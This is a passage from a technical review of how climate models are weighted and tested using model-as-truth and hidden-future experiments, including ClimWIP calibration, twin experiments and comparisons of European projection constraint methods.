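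The evidence against the hottest models is not final. *GCMagicc v1* suggests that the "hot model" problem may be temporary, since recent studies point towards higher warming. A researcher who removes every hot future from the test is assuming that the real future won't be hot. It is safer to exclude a stand-in only if its simulated past is much further from the ensemble than the real observations are, and to publish the scores with and without it. O'Reilly and colleagues did something similar by reporting the high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity runs separately.

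### The same precaution in other sciences

Researchers in other fields have long known that a test is too easy when the same model produces both the truth and the estimate. In an inverse problem, a scientist works back from measured effects to a hidden cause, for example from echoes to the shape of the object that reflected them. David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" for testing an inverse method on artificial data from the same model that the method uses. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) quotes them as saying that the data should come from a solver "which has no connection to the inverse solver".

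Wirgin doubts that this is always good advice, and a simple case of the kind he analyses shows why. Suppose a measurement d depends on a hidden quantity p through d = p − p², and p is 0.4, so the measurement is 0.24. An analyst who assumes the cruder formula d = p will estimate 0.24, which is 40% too low. Committing the crime by using the original formula recovers 0.4 exactly, but also shows that 0.6 fits equally well, so this measurement alone cannot determine p.

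Testing a method on data from the same model it uses is therefore useful as a first step. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that image the inside of a body from electrical measurements on its surface, treats failure on such data as a sign that something is wrong with the program. For the next stage it recommends an independent model, or at least a much finer computational grid that isn't just a subdivision of the original one. *AdjointFlow* (2026) follows this practice by training a machine-learning method for seismic and wave-scattering problems on data from one numerical scheme and also testing it on data from less accurate ones.

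The five-model weighting rule fails even the easy test when model F is treated as the truth. Its weighted average is less accurate than the unweighted average, even though the ensemble contains an exact copy of the right answer.

Data assimilation, which feeds observations into a running model to keep it close to reality, raises a similar problem. In an "identical twin" experiment, one run of a model serves as the truth, and the researcher corrects another run of the same model with noisy observations taken from the first. This design is still common, and *Glacier data assimilation on an Arctic glacier* (2025) uses it with four artificial truths that combine high or low snowfall with fast or slow changes in how much sunlight the snow reflects. In a "nonidentical twin" experiment, the truth comes from a different model, and in a "fraternal twin" experiment, it comes from the same model in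 a substantially different configuration.

*Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments* (Yu, Fennel and colleagues, 2019) compared the two main designs in the Gulf of Mexico. In both, the researchers corrected the same ocean model with simulated satellite measurements of sea level and surface temperature. The truth was another run of that model in one design and the output of a different model in the other. The table shows how much the corrections reduced the error.

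| Quantity | Identical twin | Nonidentical twin |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 45% | 29% |
| Salinity | 21% | 11% |
| Current velocity | 46% | 25% |

The identical twin exaggerated the benefit of the satellites and understated the value of measurements below the surface. Adding dense temperature and salinity profiles down to 1,000 metres increased the reduction in salinity error from 11% to 23% with the nonidentical twin, but only from 21% to 27% with the identical one. An agency that relied on the identical twin might spend too little on instruments that measure the deep water. Even the nonidentical twin was not fully independent, because the model used as truth also supplied starting and boundary conditions for the model under test.

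Yu and colleagues had checked both designs beforehand against a rule much like the similarity condition, which is that an uncorrected run should drift from the artificial truth about as fast as it drifts from the real ocean. For sea level, the error grew by 0.042 cm per day against real observations, 0.040 against the identical twin and 0.048 against the nonidentical one. Both designs passed, but the identical twin still gave misleading results. The researchers conclude that checking one property is not enough, and they recommend also comparing the improvement in the artificial test with the improvement from real observations. A climate scientist can at least compare distances in several quantities before accepting a model as the truth.

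## Choosing what past evidence to use and how strongly to weight it

The weights in the five-model example came from one quantity, the past warming trend, and one setting, s = 0.05 °C per decade. A researcher with a real archive has to choose both. They can compute weights from almost any quantity that satellites or weather stations measure, but the weights improve a projection only if models that match the truth in that quantity also tend to match the truth in the future.

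### When a good fit carries over

Abramowitz and colleagues use the term transitivity to mean that a model's good fit in one setting carries over to another. Temporal transitivity means it carries over to another period or timescale, for example from monthly averages to daily extremes. Metric transitivity means it carries over to a different quantity. Researchers have often just assumed this, for instance by weighting models on their seasonal climate and treating the result as a constraint on climate sensitivity. Spatial transitivity means it carries over to a different place or scale. One group tested this for evaporation from land by applying weights at locations not used to derive them.

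A researcher could test for temporal transitivity in the real record by fitting to the earlier part and testing on the later part. But good observations usually cover 60 years at most, and a projection for 2090 involves far more warming than those years contain. In their 2017 paper on weighting, Knutti and colleagues add that modellers have already used the recent decades to develop their models, and that a single climate history is not enough to judge skill when chance fluctuations are large. Model-as-truth tests give researchers more histories to work with, because each model simulates both a past and a future.

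Herger and colleagues ran a model-as-truth test for surface air temperature, using a model's output as pseudo-observations. They selected the subsets of models that came closest to the pseudo-observations for 1956–2013, then checked how well those subsets matched them through 2100. Subsets selected on average temperature still did well in the later period. Selecting on the linear temperature trend also improved the fit to the past, but that improvement did not last.

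Past evidence about average temperature carries over to the future because a model's biases are very persistent. Krinner and Flanner (2018), in *Striking stationarity of large-scale climate model bias patterns under strong climate change*, compared each model's map of biases in the pre-industrial climate with many models' bias maps under quadrupled carbon dioxide. In almost all cases, the most similar map came from the same model, whereas random guessing in an ensemble of thirty would find that model one time in thirty. Krinner and Flanner found much the same when they compared two historical periods.

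Their result concerns the spatial pattern of the biases more than the size, because they compared the maps by correlation. A bias that grew by half everywhere would give the same correlation as one that stayed constant. Nobody has observations of a world with quadrupled carbon dioxide, so the reference for that world must come from models, and a bias common to all of them would not show up.

A persistent bias also matters less for some predictions than for others. Suppose a model is 2 °C too cold today and still 2 °C too cold in 2090. Its temperature for 2090 is wrong by 2 °C, but its warming is exactly right, because subtracting one temperature from the other cancels the bias. How well a model matches today's average temperature can therefore be an excellent guide to the accuracy of its future temperature but useless for judging its future warming.

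This may explain most of the contrast with a test on summer temperatures in China. In *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant*, Li, Zhang and Jiang (2024) tried to predict the change in summer temperature, not the temperature itself. They used large sets of runs from three climate models with different climate sensitivities as the truth, and weighted the CMIP6 models to match them. Weights based on the past average climate did not improve the projections. Weights based on the regional temperature trend worked best, while trends in single grid boxes were too uncertain to be a good guide.

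The two tests still seem to disagree about trends, and noise is a likely reason. Suppose the models' underlying trends typically differ by 0.05 °C per decade, and internal variability adds random differences of the same size. Half of the variance in the simulated trends is then noise. If the random differences are three times as large (0.15 °C per decade), as they might be in a single grid box, only a tenth of the variance reflects real differences between the models. Averaging over a region removes some of the noise because local fluctuations partly cancel.

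The search procedure probably matters too. Herger and colleagues searched for the combination of runs whose average fitted best. Some combinations fit a past trend well because their chance fluctuations happen to add up to the right figure, which won't continue into the future. Li and colleagues weighted each model by its own performance and its independence from the others, which leaves less room for chance fits. But the truths in their test came from only three models. Many runs of one model reduce the noise, but they all share its response to greenhouse gases, so the test covered just three different futures.

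With real observations, the weighting hardly changed the best estimate of summer warming by mid-century under high emissions. In the preprint by Li and colleagues, the weighted estimate is 2.3 °C, and the uncertainty range is 18% narrower than without weights, mainly because the upper end came down. The narrowing is greatest in the northern Tibetan Plateau in the preprint but in southeast China in the published version, so the regional detail seems less robust than the overall result.

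Past averages can still matter for a projected change when the response depends on the starting point, as it does for Arctic sea ice. Some of the models that Knutti and colleagues examined have almost no September ice today, and others have more ice in 2100 than the Arctic has now. A model with no ice left can't be used to project how fast the Arctic's remaining ice will melt, even if its warming trend is accurate.

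### Mixing several kinds of evidence

Of the measures Brunner and colleagues considered, the past temperature trend had the highest correlation with future warming, but it also varied most between runs of the same model. They therefore combined it with four more stable measures: the maps of average temperature and average air pressure, and the year-to-year variability of each. They removed the global average from the first two maps because a model's overall temperature bias is not correlated with its projected warming.

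Brunner and colleagues then ran a leave-one-model-out test on the 33 CMIP6 models, varying the trend's share of the mixture from zero to 100%. Every mixture tended to improve median skill over the unweighted ensemble, by up to 25% for the middle of the century. The mixtures differed more clearly in the rounds where weighting reduced skill. Balanced mixtures limited these losses better than extreme ones, and the team chose 50% for the trend and about 13% for each of the other measures.

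Researchers combine several measures because a model can match one by accident, but is much less likely to match the trend, the variability and the pressure patterns that way. Combining measures weakens the constraint, because few models are outstanding in everything and the weights become more equal as the researcher adds measures. An irrelevant measure also adds noise, so there should be a physical reason to include each one.

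Optimising an ensemble for a single variable can make its estimates of other variables worse and its uncertainty range too narrow. Herger and other researchers found this in work on future Australian rainfall, which the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes summarises in *How climate projections change with different model subsets*. They improved both performance and the uncertainty range only when they optimised for several variables separately and then merged the results.

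### Setting the strength

Brunner and colleagues used a method called ClimWIP (climate model weighting by independence and performance). It calculates performance weights with the formula from the five-model example, where a smaller s means stronger weighting. To choose s, they run a leave-one-model-out test and count how many of the truths fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted prediction. They repeat this for different values of s and keep the smallest one for which at least 80% of the truths fall in that range.

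With equal weights, roughly 80% of the models treated as truth fall inside the range automatically, because the percentiles come from similar models. Stronger weighting narrows the range, so some truths drop out unless the weighting also moves the range towards them. The rule therefore allows only as much narrowing as the past evidence can support. If a measure is unrelated to the future, the range narrows without moving towards the truths, and the rule raises s until the weights are nearly equal.

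Choosing the strength that gives the highest correlation between predicted and true futures can go wrong, even without the awkward model F. The table shows this using only A, B, C and D, whose futures follow their past trends closely. The last two columns are for the round in which A is the truth, and the spread is the weighted standard deviation of the predicted futures.

| Weighting | Correlation | RMSE (°C) | Error for A (°C) | Spread for A (°C) |
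|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1.00 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| s = 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| s = 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The plain average has a correlation of −1 because removing a hot model always leaves a cooler average. Stronger weighting improves both the correlation and the RMSE. But at s = 0.02, nearly all the weight goes to A's closest neighbour, B, and the spread almost disappears. The truth is then about ten standard deviations from the estimate, compared with two for equal weights. Maximising the correlation or minimising the RMSE alone does not prevent the range from shrinking.

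Knutti and colleagues had the same problem with Arctic sea ice. Choosing s by correlation alone would have given a very small value, which would have matched the observed decline in ice even better and projected a faster loss. They instead required about 90% of the truths to fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which set a minimum s of 0.37. Part of the recent decline may be natural variability, so matching it too closely could have meant treating a temporary fluctuation as a lasting trend.

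The quality of the calibration depends on which models are treated as the truth. When Knutti and colleagues used one model per institution, the minimum rose to 0.57, and the future ranges would have been about 20% wider. Near-copies had made the predictions look better than they were. But they also thought 0.57 might be too cautious, because the weights then have to be loose enough to capture a few models with extreme behaviour. They see no objective way to choose the best value.

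Brunner and colleagues found values between 0.35 and 0.58, depending on the period and the emission scenario, and used the average, 0.43, throughout. They measure distances relative to the median model, so these values have no units. At 0.43, small differences in past performance can change the weights a great deal. For example, a model at a distance of 0.7 gets about sixteen times the weight of a model at 1.

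### Tuning and testing on different models

If a researcher chooses a setting because it did well on certain truths, its score on those truths is not a fair test. Suppose someone tries ten useless settings, and chance typically moves each measured gain up or down by five percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will show an average gain of almost 8%. Neighbouring settings usually give similar scores, which makes the effect smaller, but the bias is always in the method's favour. The 80% count has the same weakness, because the researcher chose s to make it come out right for the models used in the calibration.

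Brunner and colleagues therefore fixed the strength of the weighting and the mixture of measures before they tested the full method, including its correction for related models, on the 27 CMIP5 truths described earlier. Median skill still rose for both periods and both emission scenarios, though the gains were somewhat smaller than in the CMIP6 test and the risk of losing skill was slightly higher.

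Differences between the generations, rather than the loss of the tuning advantage, may have caused some of the drop in performance, though they may also have helped the method. Brunner and colleagues mapped the change in skill for mid-century under high emissions and found gains almost everywhere. The main exception was the North Atlantic, the only region where the unweighted CMIP6 average warmed less than the CMIP5 models. Weighting reduced the projected warming there too, which slightly increased the error.

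This pattern suggests that the method's gain came partly from lowering the projections of an ensemble that ran hotter than the models used as truth. Lowering every CMIP6 projection by a fixed amount might have achieved some of the same gain. Researchers could use that simpler method as a baseline to measure how much of the gain depends on the weights.

If the researcher now adjusts the method to do better on CMIP5, those models become tuning data too, and the next test needs new models to serve as the truth. With only one archive, the researcher can repeat the tuning in every round, though this takes more computing time. Each round's tuning must leave out the model that serves as the truth and any models closely related to it.

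### From the test to a projection

Brunner and colleagues used real observations only after these tests, averaging two reconstructions of the climate from 1980 to 2014. The best-performing model, GFDL-ESM4, received about 13% of the total weight, four times an equal share. MIROC-ES2L, CanESM5 and HadGEM3-GC31-LL received about 0.1% each. Every model with a very strong response to rising carbon dioxide received less than an equal share.

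The weighting therefore lowered the projected warming. The figures below are for 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014, and the likely range should contain the truth with 66% probability.

| Scenario | Unweighted mean (°C) | Weighted mean (°C) | Weighted likely range (°C) | Change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 to 4.6 | −13% |
| Low emissions | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.4 | −24% |

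The test on CMIP5 gives some reason to prefer the weighted figures. But the weighting also lowered the projection in its worst round, when MIROC-ESM was treated as the truth, and this made the projection less accurate. A planner whose main concern is extreme warming should therefore also consider the unweighted range.

### Whether weighting is worth the risk

In 2010, Weigel, Knutti and two colleagues argued that inappropriate weights can lose more than optimal weights can gain. According to Weigel's later summary, they compared equal, optimal, random and worst possible weights in a simple mathematical model of two climate models. To see why, suppose the two models' errors are independent, with an average squared error of 1 for the better model and 2 for the worse one.

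| Weights (better model, worse model) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Best: two thirds, one third | 0.67 |
| Equal: one half each | 0.75 |
| Reversed: one third, two thirds | 1.00 |

Compared with equal weights, the best weights reduce the squared error by 0.08, but reversing them increases it by 0.25, three times as much. The ratio is the same for any two models with independent errors, because squared error grows with the square of the distance from the best weights, and the reversed weights are twice as far away as the equal ones. If the only possible mistake is reversing the weights, a researcher needs to be more than 75% sure which model is better before weighting reduces the squared error on average.

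Weigel doubts that climate scientists can often be so sure. A simplified description of clouds that works today may fail in a warmer climate, and processes that are minor now, such as carbon-cycle feedbacks, may become important. Weigel concludes that equal weights may be safer for many applications unless what scientists observe is clearly related to what they want to predict.

Knutti and colleagues replied in 2017 that this danger is serious mainly when there are few models or when a few get most of the weight. If the chosen measure is unrelated to the projection, the weights are effectively random, and random weights make little difference in a large ensemble. A calculation supports this under the same-distribution reading, in which the errors of equally good models have a correlation of 0.5. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, random weighting raises the expected squared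 error by 11% for two models but only 3% for thirty, compared with equal weighting.

The reply is less convincing when the weights are systematically wrong. If several models match the past for the same wrong reason, their weights will all be too high, and adding more models like them won't fix the error. Weighting by past performance can also reduce the effective number of models well below the number in the archive, which brings back some of the risks of a small ensemble.

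Knutti and colleagues point out that equal weighting also has risks. It gives a plainly unsuitable model as much weight as any other, and it counts a model several times if it exists in several copies. They recommend judging models by their suitability for a particular prediction instead of looking for the best model overall, so a model may get a high weight for sea ice and a low one for rainfall. Where nobody knows which measures matter, they accept that equal weights may be the safest choice.

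Both positions make weighting depend on a known relation between past and future, and they differ mainly over how often such a relation exists. Knutti and colleagues want researchers who use weights to publish the unweighted results as well, give a physical reason for every measure, and repeat the analysis with other measures, datasets and periods. If the projection changes much, the weighting is probably too strong.

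### Weighting single models or the whole ensemble

A newer dispute is about what should earn a model more weight. In ClimWIP, each model is assessed individually. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, a June 2026 preprint by Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, compares this with methods that choose weights so that the models' weighted average best matches the observations. The results can differ sharply. If one model is 1 °C too hot and another 3 °C too cold, individual weighting favours the first. Weighting the whole ensemble gives the second model a quarter of the weight, because the errors then cancel exactly.

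Grusdt and colleagues use two artificial models to show how the approaches handle duplicates. The first is perfect in the Eastern Hemisphere and has random errors in the Western, and the second is the other way round, so each should get half the weight. With individual weighting, the first model's share fell to one third when the second appeared twice, and to one eleventh when it appeared ten times. With ensemble weighting it stayed at one half, because another copy adds nothing new to the average.

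This is a real advantage, but the comparison left out the part of ClimWIP that deals with duplicates. The full method divides each model's performance weight by

1 + Σ exp(−(S/t)²)

where S is the distance to another model, t is a constant that determines which models count as close, and the sum runs over all the other models. Each of ten identical copies has nine others at a distance of zero, so the method divides its weight by at least ten, and together the copies count about as much as one model. The correction is less exact for models that are merely related, and it requires the researcher to choose t. Ensemble weighting needs no separate correction.

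Its main weakness is the uncertainty range. The method produces a probability distribution over many sets of weights rather than a single set. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each set is before any comparison with observations. Each set gives one average of the models, and these averages vary less than the models themselves, so the range can narrow before the researcher has used any data.

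The size of this effect follows from the Dirichlet prior that Grusdt and colleagues use. When its parameter α is small, most of the weight tends to go to a few models. For N models, the variance of the weighted averages under the prior is the variance of the models divided by Nα + 1. With 38 models and α = 1, which makes every set of weights equally likely, the standard deviation of the weighted averages is only 16% of the models' standard deviation. With α = 1/38 it is 71%, so the unweighted range should be about 1.4 times as wide as the range from the prior alone.

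Grusdt and colleagues found almost the same result in a projection to 2100 with 38 CMIP6 models. Even with α = 1/N, which they recommend, the unweighted 90% range was on average 1.36 times as wide as the prior range. With α = 1 the range was far narrower, and comparing the models with the evidence hardly changed it. They therefore ask researchers to publish the prior projection alongside the final one, so that readers can see how much of the narrowing came from data.

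Their projection also used little data. They judged the weighted averages only by climate sensitivity, using a published estimate of its likely values. Abramowitz and colleagues mention a rough rule of ten data points per model for simple regression problems. For 38 models that would be 380 data points, so it isn't surprising that the prior had so much influence.

The approaches also differ in how they combine several measures. In another artificial example, Grusdt and colleagues fitted two models to temperature and air pressure together and got a total error of 0.21, against 0.23 when they fitted each variable separately and averaged the weights. Separate fits worked better in the Australian rainfall study, but the two results need not conflict. Grusdt and colleagues measured the error on the same data they had fitted, while the Australian study also considered whether the uncertainty range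 was wide enough. A joint fit can be closer to the observations and still give a range that is too narrow.

It is still unclear whether ensemble weighting predicts the future better than ClimWIP. Grusdt and colleagues mention model-as-truth tests as an option for weights based on historical data, but they checked their own weights against the temperature record from 1950 to 2014. The error fell only from 0.582 to 0.580 °C. They had expected little improvement because climate sensitivity has little influence on warming over that period. A model-as-truth test could check the approach's riskiest assumption, that errors that cancel in the past will keep cancelling. This is plausible for average temperature because bias patterns persist. For warming, however, the errors that have to cancel are differences in how the models respond to greenhouse gases, and a match with today's climate may reveal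 little about those differences.

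## Comparing rival methods on futures they have not seen

ClimWIP evaluates each model separately, while the method of Grusdt and colleagues evaluates the models' weighted average. It is hard to tell which method predicts better because their developers tested them on different data with different scores. Most constraint methods have this problem. *ClimLoco1.0* (Portmann, Chavent and Swingedouw, 2025) notes that research groups develop their methods individually, and that there are now so many methods that choosing one is very difficult.

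The European test by O'Reilly and colleagues is a good example of a fair comparison. All five groups used the same 125 anonymous records, covering 1860–2014, to predict changes for the same regions, seasons and period. The organisers revealed the futures only after every group had submitted its projections, so nobody could adjust a method after seeing its score.

The CMIP6 runs came from a public archive, so the test relied on participants not matching an anonymous record to its model and looking up the future. ClimWIP had also been shaped indirectly by CMIP6 futures. Its developers had added the past temperature trend to its measures because of results from Brunner and colleagues, who had tested that choice on the futures of CMIP6 models. The advantage was probably small, since ClimWIP did not rank first.

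### How the five methods work

- REA (reliability ensemble averaging) gives more weight to models with a small bias in the variable it predicts. It also gives less weight to models whose projections lie far from the others, so it treats agreement between models as evidence.
- CALL (calibration of large ensembles) starts from many runs of a single model. It separates the changes caused by atmospheric circulation from the rest, rescales each part to fit the observed record, and applies the same scaling to the future.
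- ClimWIP is the weighting method of Brunner and colleagues, here with seven measures of past performance.
- KCC (kriging for climate change) treats the models' long-term responses as a bell curve of possible climate histories and futures, then updates the curve with the observed record.
- ASK (named after Allen, Stott and Kettleborough) assumes that models simulate the pattern of change correctly but may get its size wrong. It finds the factor that best scales the simulated past to the observed one, then multiplies the future change by it.

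The five-model example shows how weighting differs from the other approaches. A very simple relative of KCC fits a straight line relating the models' future warming to their past trends. When D is treated as the truth, the line fitted to A, B, C and F predicts 4.10 °C, which is hotter than any of those four models and close to D's 4.2 °C. Weighting gave 3.35 °C.

A line can also have a larger error than weighting. With F as the truth, the line predicts 2.85 °C and weighting predicts 3.01 °C, but F warms by 4.0 °C. The other four models lie almost exactly on the line, so the stated standard deviation would be only about 0.03 °C. KCC is more cautious because it allows for internal variability. If chance fluctuations in the past trend were as large as the differences between the models, the update for D would halve and the prediction would be 3.66 °C.

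### Better for temperature than for rainfall

The table shows how the constraints changed the accuracy of the projections for 2041–2060.

| | Northern Europe | Central Europe | Mediterranean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer temperature | Mostly better | Better with CALL, KCC and ASK; little change with REA and ClimWIP | Mostly better; worse with CALL |
| Winter temperature | Modest gains; worse with REA and ASK | Modest gains; worse with REA | Mostly better; worse with REA |
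| Summer rainfall | Little change | Little change; worse with ASK | Little change; worse with ASK |
| Winter rainfall | Often worse | No clear gain | No clear gain |

Summer temperature was the clearest success. Where a method did not help, it usually did little harm, and the only serious failure was CALL in the Mediterranean. KCC and ASK improved the CRPS almost entirely by making the best estimates more accurate. In northern and central Europe, CALL also brought the width of the range closer to the size of the errors. But every method's constrained projections of summer temperature were still overconfident, and REA increased the overconfidence in those two regions.

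For rainfall, the unconstrained model projections were about as accurate as the constrained ones, and in winter often more accurate. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore advise caution with constrained rainfall projections outside the tropics.

### Why rainfall is harder to constrain

Their first explanation is that the signal in the past record is too weak relative to the noise. Over Europe, summer warming already stands out from internal variability. Winter temperatures fluctuate more, and regional rainfall fluctuates widely compared with any long-term change so far.

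According to Portmann and colleagues, if a past quantity has a correlation of ρ with the future across models, observing it without noise reduces the variance of the projection by a share of ρ². Noise lowers the best possible reduction to ρ²S/(S + N), where S is the variance of the real differences between models in that quantity and N is the variance of the noise. A method that treats the noisy record as exact moves its estimate too far. The table uses a correlation of 0.8 and sets the squared error without any constraint to 1.

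| Noise compared with signal (N/S) | Squared error, allowing for noise | Squared error, ignoring noise |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Four times | 0.87 | 2.92 |

A method that ignores noise does almost as well as one that allows for it when the signal is strong. With a weak signal, allowing for noise brings only a small improvement, but ignoring it almost triples the squared error. This could explain why constraints often made winter rainfall projections worse, although the five methods allow for noise in different ways and to different degrees.

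The CMIP6 models probably also understate how much Europe's winters vary by chance. If so, the records in the test were less noisy than real ones, and the modest gains for winter temperature may be smaller in practice.

The second explanation is atmospheric circulation, the large-scale pattern of winds that steers storms and rain. In Europe, circulation largely determines how rainfall changes from decade to decade, and several modelling studies attribute future Mediterranean drying to circulation changes. None of the five methods directly constrains those changes, and some do not account for circulation at all.

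If the main problem is noise, constraints on rainfall should improve as the record lengthens and the signal strengthens, but if it is circulation, researchers will need different methods. The test cannot show which problem matters more because no group tried to constrain circulation directly. Observations already show a drying trend that ought to be useful, and O'Reilly and colleagues leave open why the methods fail to make use of it.

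### Pooling the projections

The organisers also combined the five methods by pooling 5,000 equally likely outcomes drawn from each constrained projection. The pooled projection had the best average rank across the three regions for both summer and winter temperature, although individual methods sometimes beat it in a particular region. For winter rainfall in northern Europe, it was less accurate than the unconstrained projection.

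Pooling helped partly because the methods extract different information from the same record. The correlations between their best estimates were mostly below about 0.7, so some of their errors cancelled. Pooling also widened ranges that were too narrow. The variance of a pooled projection equals the average variance of its members plus the variance of their best estimates. The squared error of its best estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their best estimates. Disagreement between methods therefore improves the spread/error ratio by increasing the spread and reducing the error.

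Suppose each method has a standard deviation of 0.4 °C and a typical error of 0.6 °C, so the ratio of spread to error is 0.67. If their best estimates differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the pooled spread is 0.50 °C and the pooled error is 0.52 °C, which raises the ratio to 0.96, close to the ideal of one. If the original ranges had been wide enough, the pooled range would have been too wide.

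This is roughly what happened for Mediterranean summers, where CALL performed so badly that it greatly inflated the spread of the pooled projection. In the invented example, raising one method's standard deviation from 0.4 to 2 °C, without changing its best estimates, doubles the pooled spread to about 1.0 °C and raises the ratio to 1.9, which is severe underconfidence. CALL affected the pooled best estimate much less, because it contributed only a fifth of it, and the pooled estimate was still more accurate than any single method's. A user could drop CALL for this region, but would then need new test cases to find out how well the remaining four methods perform together.

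Pooling helped most with unlikely outcomes. A reliable projection should have about 1% of outcomes below its 1st percentile and 1% above its 99th. Outcomes fell outside these limits far more often with the individual methods, especially at the hot end, while the pooled projection came close to 1% in almost all cases. For very hot summers, this was because CALL and ASK can scale a projection beyond the range of the original models.

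### How far to trust the ranking

The largest relative improvements and most of the overconfidence came from the 87 runs with a climate sensitivity above the CMIP5 range. But the constraints also improved the temperature projections for the other 38 runs, whose errors were generally smaller to begin with. The observed record is closer to the CMIP5-era ensembles than many of the CMIP6 runs are, so there would be much less reason to use the constraints on real observations if they had helped only with the most sensitive models.

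The ranking of the methods is less secure, because the methods started from different ensembles. CALL used one model. For temperature, ASK used 25 runs from nine models. It needs experiments with greenhouse gases alone, which few CMIP5 models had run, and the organisers did not want to restrict every method to such a small set. A method could therefore get a good CRPS because it started from a good ensemble, and the more accurate constrained projections tended to come from the more accurate unconstrained ones. The skill score corrects for the starting point but favours methods that started badly. A follow-up could run every method twice, once on its preferred ensemble and once on a small common one.

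The ASK group also withheld its constraint whenever the scaling factor was clearly negative, because a negative factor would mean the climate had responded in the opposite direction to the simulation. This is sensible in practice, but leaving out difficult cases may give a method a better average score than a method tested on all of them. A fair comparison would include how often each method's constraint was withheld and score the unconstrained projection in those cases.

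Many of the 125 runs are repeat runs of the same models, so the bootstrap ranges, which treat each run as a separate case, are probably too narrow.

These problems affect the ranking of the methods more than the overall finding that constraints improve temperature projections. For Central European summers, O'Reilly and colleagues suggest CALL or KCC for general accuracy and pooling for users concerned about extremes. Where nobody has run a comparable test, they consider pooling more reasonable than picking one method. With real observations, the pooled projection for northern Europe under high emissions has a median summer warming of less than 2 °C by 2041–2060, relative to 1995–2014, and a 90% range from less than 1 °C to about 3 °C. The median is over 2 °C for central Europe and the Mediterranean.

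### Hidden futures in other tests

*Making climate projections conditional on historical observations* (Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett, 2021) tested KCC on global temperature using futures hidden from the method. Two projects from 2026 apply the idea to climate models that learn from data. The tests hide different things, so what counts as a leak also differs.

| Test | What the method receives | What stays hidden | What would be a leak |
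|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly and colleagues | One CMIP6 run up to 2014; complete CMIP5 runs | The run's changes by 2041–2060 | The name of the run |
| Ribes and colleagues | One CMIP6 run up to 2019; complete runs of other CMIP6 models | Its model's warming by 2081–2100 | A complete run of the same model |
| Watson-Parris and colleagues | One model's historical output | Its daily temperature and rainfall in a medium-emission future | Any future output from that model |
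| *GCMagicc v1*, one model at a time | One model's historical run | Its warming by the end of the century | Any future run of that model |
| *GCMagicc v1*, one family at a time | The family's historical runs; past and future runs of other families | The family's future runs | A future run from a close relative |

#### Cross-validation of KCC

For each of 66 runs, Ribes and colleagues built the initial bell curve from the other models only. They then counted how often the 90% range contained the true warming.

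| Projection | Every run counts equally | Every model counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 58% | 89% |
| Constrained with KCC | 86% | 91% |

The columns differ because 25 of the 66 runs came from one very hot Canadian model, CanESM5, so a range that misses this model misses 38% of the runs. Counting every model equally is fairer, and by that measure KCC achieved its intended 90% coverage. With real observations, the constraint roughly halved the width of the late-century range. For 2100 under high emissions, it changed the projection from 5.4 ± 1.9 °C to 4.9 ± 1.1 °C above the 1850–1900 level.

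The unconstrained figure of 89% is expected, because each truth comes from the same archive as the prediction. The constrained figure of 91% is better evidence, because a much narrower range can keep that coverage only if the past record helps to predict each model's future. Some held-out models still had close relatives in the ensemble, as with the French models CNRM-CM6-1 and CNRM-ESM2-1. This probably helped KCC less than it would have helped a weighting method, because KCC uses the average and the overall pattern of differences between models and cannot give one relative most of the weight.

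KCC did well here, but its projections for European summers were overconfident. The European test was harder because regional temperature is harder to predict than global temperature and because the test took its truths from another generation of models. Ribes and colleagues found direct evidence that the generation matters when they applied the same real observations to CMIP5 and CMIP6. The two constrained versions of the past agreed very well, but the warming projected for 2100 was 10–15% higher with CMIP6. Cross-validation within either archive would not have revealed this gap, which is partly due to differences in the emission scenarios.

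#### Machine-learned climate models

Watson-Parris and colleagues designed a test in which a developer trains a machine-learning model on the historical output of a conventional climate model, then uses it to predict the climate model's future output. They provide three targets with very different climate sensitivities: CESM2 (5.2 °C), MPI-ESM (3.6 °C) and GISS ModelE2 (2.3 °C). A method might match one of them by luck, but is much less likely to match all three. Only CESM2 is compulsory, however, and a method that always predicts strong warming could do well on it, so results for CESM2 alone deserve less confidence.

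Developers may also train on other climate models' simulations of the future, but only if those models predate 2015. Modelling centres may have used recent observations to adjust newer models, so training on them could reveal information about the years reserved for testing. The rules also forbid training on the reconstructions of ancient climates used as a separate test, and on any observations from 2015 onwards, including reanalyses, which combine observations with a weather model.

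Every entry needs a "model card" that lists its training data, together with a declaration that the developers used none of the forbidden material. Entries that break the rule on recent observations appear separately as "non-conforming", and conventional models tuned to those observations get an asterisk. The hidden futures are already public, so the system depends on honest declarations, as the European test did. Related models pose a further risk. A method trained on the future of NESM3, which shares its atmosphere model with a version of MPI-ESM, could score well on MPI-ESM partly because the two models are similar.

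Watson-Parris and colleagues also scored existing CMIP6 models against observations since 2015, and temperature was again more informative than rainfall. On a scale where the median model scores zero, scores for global temperature ranged from −2.6 to +0.7. Scores for global rainfall barely differed between models, because the observed year-to-year variation was larger than the spread within their ensembles.

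*GCMagicc v1* tests an emulator trained only on a reconstruction of the real climate since 1940. Its projections had a narrow range, which seemed to show that observations alone could greatly reduce the uncertainty about future warming. The test trained the same design on each climate model's past and compared its predictions with that model's future, which the emulator had not seen. The errors were considerable, and once they were added to the projection, its range was no narrower than the IPCC's for the middle and upper emission scenarios.

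The main version of the emulator has an easier task because it receives the global temperature as an input. A good match with global temperature is therefore no evidence of skill. The held-out scenario also has medium emissions, between the higher and lower ones used in training, so the developers describe the test as a check of fidelity, not of extrapolation.

The emulator developers' test by model family gave 90% ranges about 2.3 °C wide for every scenario. The IPCC's range is 0.8 °C wide for the lowest-emission scenario and 2.4 °C wide for the highest. The developers pooled the errors from all scenarios, which makes the comparison unfair to the emulator at the low end. Its range for the lowest scenario includes less warming than has already happened. Pooling matters less at the high end, but the emulator's range there is still only about as narrow as the IPCC's.

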